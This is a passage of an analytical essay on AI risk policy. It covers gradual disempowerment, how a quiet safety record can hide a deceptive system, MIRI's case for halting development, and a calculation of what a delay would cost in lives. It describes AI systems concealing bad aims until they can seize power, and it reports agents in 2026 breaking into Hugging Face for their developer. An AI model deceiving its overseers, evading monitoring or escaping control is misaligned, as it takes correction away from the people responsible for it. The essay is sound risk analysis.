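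Ordinary people may resist long before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better, as if society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects movements for and against AI, and sudden changes of direction caused by what people expect to happen. This makes a quiet loss of control less likely, but it also means that steady technical progress could cause serious social conflict.

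Kulveit and his co-authors suggest safeguards including legally required human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, stronger democratic institutions and AI delegates that represent individual people. Taxes would protect incomes, but people can live comfortably on government payments without having a say in how the government works. Legal oversight would protect people's influence only if the overseers understood what they were approving and could refuse it. Mowshowitz, who welcomed their paper, wrote that he knew of no good solution.

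The authors also propose measuring how much influence people still have. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI use don't measure this, because a programmer who lets AI write all the code may have gained power rather than lost it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, also distinguishes deferring to AI from being disempowered by it. Deference is harmful when it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to make value judgments that are not really their own.

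A more direct measure would be whether organisations can still manage without the AI they rely on. Once a year, a tax office or a power company could run an essential service for a week without AI, or with a different supplier's AI, and publish what broke. If fewer organisations passed this test each year, people would be losing the ability to change course, even if nothing had gone wrong.

### What a quiet record can hide

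A record without accidents is good evidence of safety for a system that would show its faults, but much weaker evidence for one that can hide them. MIRI's *The Problem* compares testing such a system to watching a person play a board game to judge whether they would abuse real power. The player knows that you are watching and that the power in the game isn't real. Even people who aren't very intelligent can behave well until they have an opportunity to seize power, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to do this easily.

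Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of having bad aims, and a well-aligned system has a 90% chance of getting through a year without an accident. The table shows how much one accident-free year should change the 20% estimate.

| What a system with bad aims would do | Its chance of a quiet year | Chance of bad aims after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Make clumsy attempts to get its way | 30% | 8% |
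| Hide its aims but have ordinary accidents | 90% | 20% |
| Hide its aims and avoid ordinary accidents too | 100% | 22% |

A year without incidents is evidence that a system is safe only if the system would be bad at hiding harmful aims. It therefore becomes weaker evidence as models become more capable and better at hiding their aims.

One reply is that clumsy deceivers should come before skilled ones. In July many of OpenAI's agents wrote down what they intended to do, which a skilled deceiver would be unlikely to do. If deception improves gradually, developers should catch much of it before any model becomes skilled enough to escape notice. MIRI answers that people draw the wrong lesson from early cases. Because the first models to attempt deception are bad at it, some observers decide that deceptive models aren't dangerous. Developers may also train a model until its suspicious reasoning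 is no longer visible, without removing whatever produced it.

Visible accidents can also prompt reforms that a quiet period would not. OpenAI's experience in 2026 comes closest to a controlled comparison. In May, staff saw warning signs, but nobody outside the company was hurt and the work continued. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused some training and rebuilt its monitoring, and Anthropic searched its own records for similar accidents. AISI tightened its tests after its own accident.

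Governments changed less. Australia's parliament held an inquiry into the Medicare breach, and the United States and China agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. But the White House accord is voluntary, and by the end of November no major government had passed a law limiting the pace of frontier AI. The changes that did happen also had more than one cause. Amodei called for a slower pace partly because AI was speeding up AI research, and might have done so without any break-ins. There is strong evidence that accidents changed company practice, but much weaker evidence that they changed national policy.

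The July breach may have done more good than harm if it led to changes that prevent a far worse one, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would stay small. Letting accidents happen so that people learn from them would be reckless. Companies could get some of the same benefit without an accident by publishing near misses and practising emergency shutdowns. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff saw in May, outsiders could have asked why the tests were still running.

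### Whether only stopping would help

MIRI considers the speed of progress much less important than whether anyone builds superintelligence. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

Their argument starts with training, which adjusts a neural network until it behaves as wanted but doesn't let developers choose the network's goals or check what they are. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate well and so produced a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped people eat well until junk food became available. A superintelligence might likewise pursue something that matched its developers' wishes during training but stopped matching them once it had more options.

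Developers normally fix such faults by trial and error. MIRI thinks this will fail for a superintelligence, because the first real test comes when the system is able to take over, and a failure might kill everyone. Arriving on schedule wouldn't make a superintelligence any safer, and people would still have little time to react to it. One that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do nearly 200 years of thinking in a week, though having to run experiments would slow it down.

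But this argument is about present methods, which could improve during a slower approach to superintelligence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI systems aligned well enough to do honest work on alignment could help make their successors more trustworthy, and those could do better work still. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks that monitoring and restricting AI of roughly human ability could allow time to find a better solution.

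MIRI doesn't trust unaligned AI to do alignment research. Much therefore depends on whether people can recognise a good answer from an AI. They can check a proof or a piece of code fairly well, but it is much harder to check a claim that a new training method will produce good aims in a system cleverer than any that exists.

The two sides also disagree about how much time researchers need. A slowdown until 2040 would give them about 14 more years, but MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. This year's accidents can't settle the disagreement. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, so training evidently did some good, but none of them had a realistic chance of taking over the world.

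MIRI's estimate is far from a consensus. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, once said that a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years was a reasonable estimate, and on another occasion put the risk above 50%. Jan Leike gave a range of 10% to 90% while leading alignment research at OpenAI. Readers who accept only the lower figures still have reason to support MIRI's most immediate proposal, an "off switch" for frontier development. Governments would track chips, monitor data centres and agree in advance on who could order a shutdown. They would need much the same system to enforce a slower pace or stop a lesser accident from spreading.

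### Whether slow adoption is protection enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the opposite. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society will absorb AI over decades, as it did electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and work around the motors. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

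Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, and failures like that make hospitals cautious. On this view, a sudden advance in a laboratory needn't cause a sudden change outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient and reduce uncertainty than restrict AI drastically. They warn that drastic measures would do much harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because the problems would then be familiar ones, such as inequality, which those measures could worsen. For example, a rule that allowed only two or three companies to run powerful models could make those companies extremely rich.

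The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most eager users, rather than the most careful institutions, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital arranging it. The most important early users would be the AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces.

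AI Futures also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress will be continuous, but takes little reassurance from this. A slope can be continuous and still be too dangerous to ski, like the face of Mount Everest. The group accepts that monitoring and access limits work well on weak systems, but compares relying on them against a superintelligence to relying on a good password against a hostile intelligence service.

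The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. AI still succeeds reliably only on short tasks in real research work, and most businesses don't use the newest models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But slow adoption elsewhere didn't stop Anthropic's research from speeding up. It also didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in were working for their own developer. Slow adoption therefore protects jobs better than it protects against an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

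Their warning about drastic controls also applies much more to some controls than to others. If AI proves to be a normal technology, a permanent ban would have done a great deal of harm, while a register of chips or a short wait between models would have done fairly little.

### What a delay would cost

About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could cure many of their diseases, some people would die because it arrived a year later. Poor families would also wait longer for the higher incomes it might bring. People could keep using existing AI in the meantime, so the loss would be only what better models would have added. The loss to health would be smaller still if laboratories already had more promising drugs than they could test on patients.

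A simple comparison counts only lives. Let D be the delay in years, s the share of deaths that more advanced AI would have prevented, and r the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive,

expected lives saved = r × 8.2 billion − D × s × 60 million

Suppose a one-year delay holds back cures that would have prevented a quarter of deaths, so 15 million more people die. If the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, it saves an expected 82 million lives, a net gain of 67 million. If it lowers the risk only to 9.9%, it saves an expected 8.2 million and does more harm than good. The delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.18 percentage points.

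| Share of deaths that AI would have prevented | Reduction needed to justify one year | Reduction needed to justify ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |
| 25% | 0.18 points | 1.8 points |
| 100% | 0.73 points | 7.3 points |

These figures double for anyone who thinks the lost income matters as much as the lost lives. They also double if the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity. Counting future generations lowers the figures, because a delay would only postpone those people's lives, while extinction would prevent them.

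Old and young people have conflicting interests that the total doesn't show. In a rich country, a healthy 30-year-old has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, and an 85-year-old about 10%. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, a year's delay is in the 30-year-old's interest if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.1 percentage points. For the 85-year-old, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than about 10 points. The two may therefore disagree about a delay even if they agree on all the facts.

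Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. There are no similar past events to count, and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. AI Futures answers that governments prepare for nuclear war even though forecasters also disagree widely about how likely it is. The table avoids part of the problem because it shows how large a reduction would be enough without assuming a level of risk.

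The answer depends most on r, which could be anything from several points to less than zero. The other uncertain input, s, changes the answer by a factor of ten. If a slowdown removed a tenth of the takeover risk, which Christiano puts at about one half, r would be 5 points. That is many times what is needed to justify a one-year delay, even if a takeover killed only half of humanity. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is little risk to remove and r is close to zero. If MIRI is right, r may also be close to zero for a one-year delay, because one year is far too short to solve alignment. If a halt led to a sudden jump in capabilities later, or let a more careless developer take the lead, r would be negative, and the delay would add to expected deaths from takeover as well as those from waiting longer for superintelligence's benefits.

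Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. Even if the risk is 90%, a one-year delay gains nothing if companies only build bigger clusters in that time. A delay could be worthwhile at a risk of just 2% if companies used the year to learn to contain their own agents and this removed a tenth of the risk.
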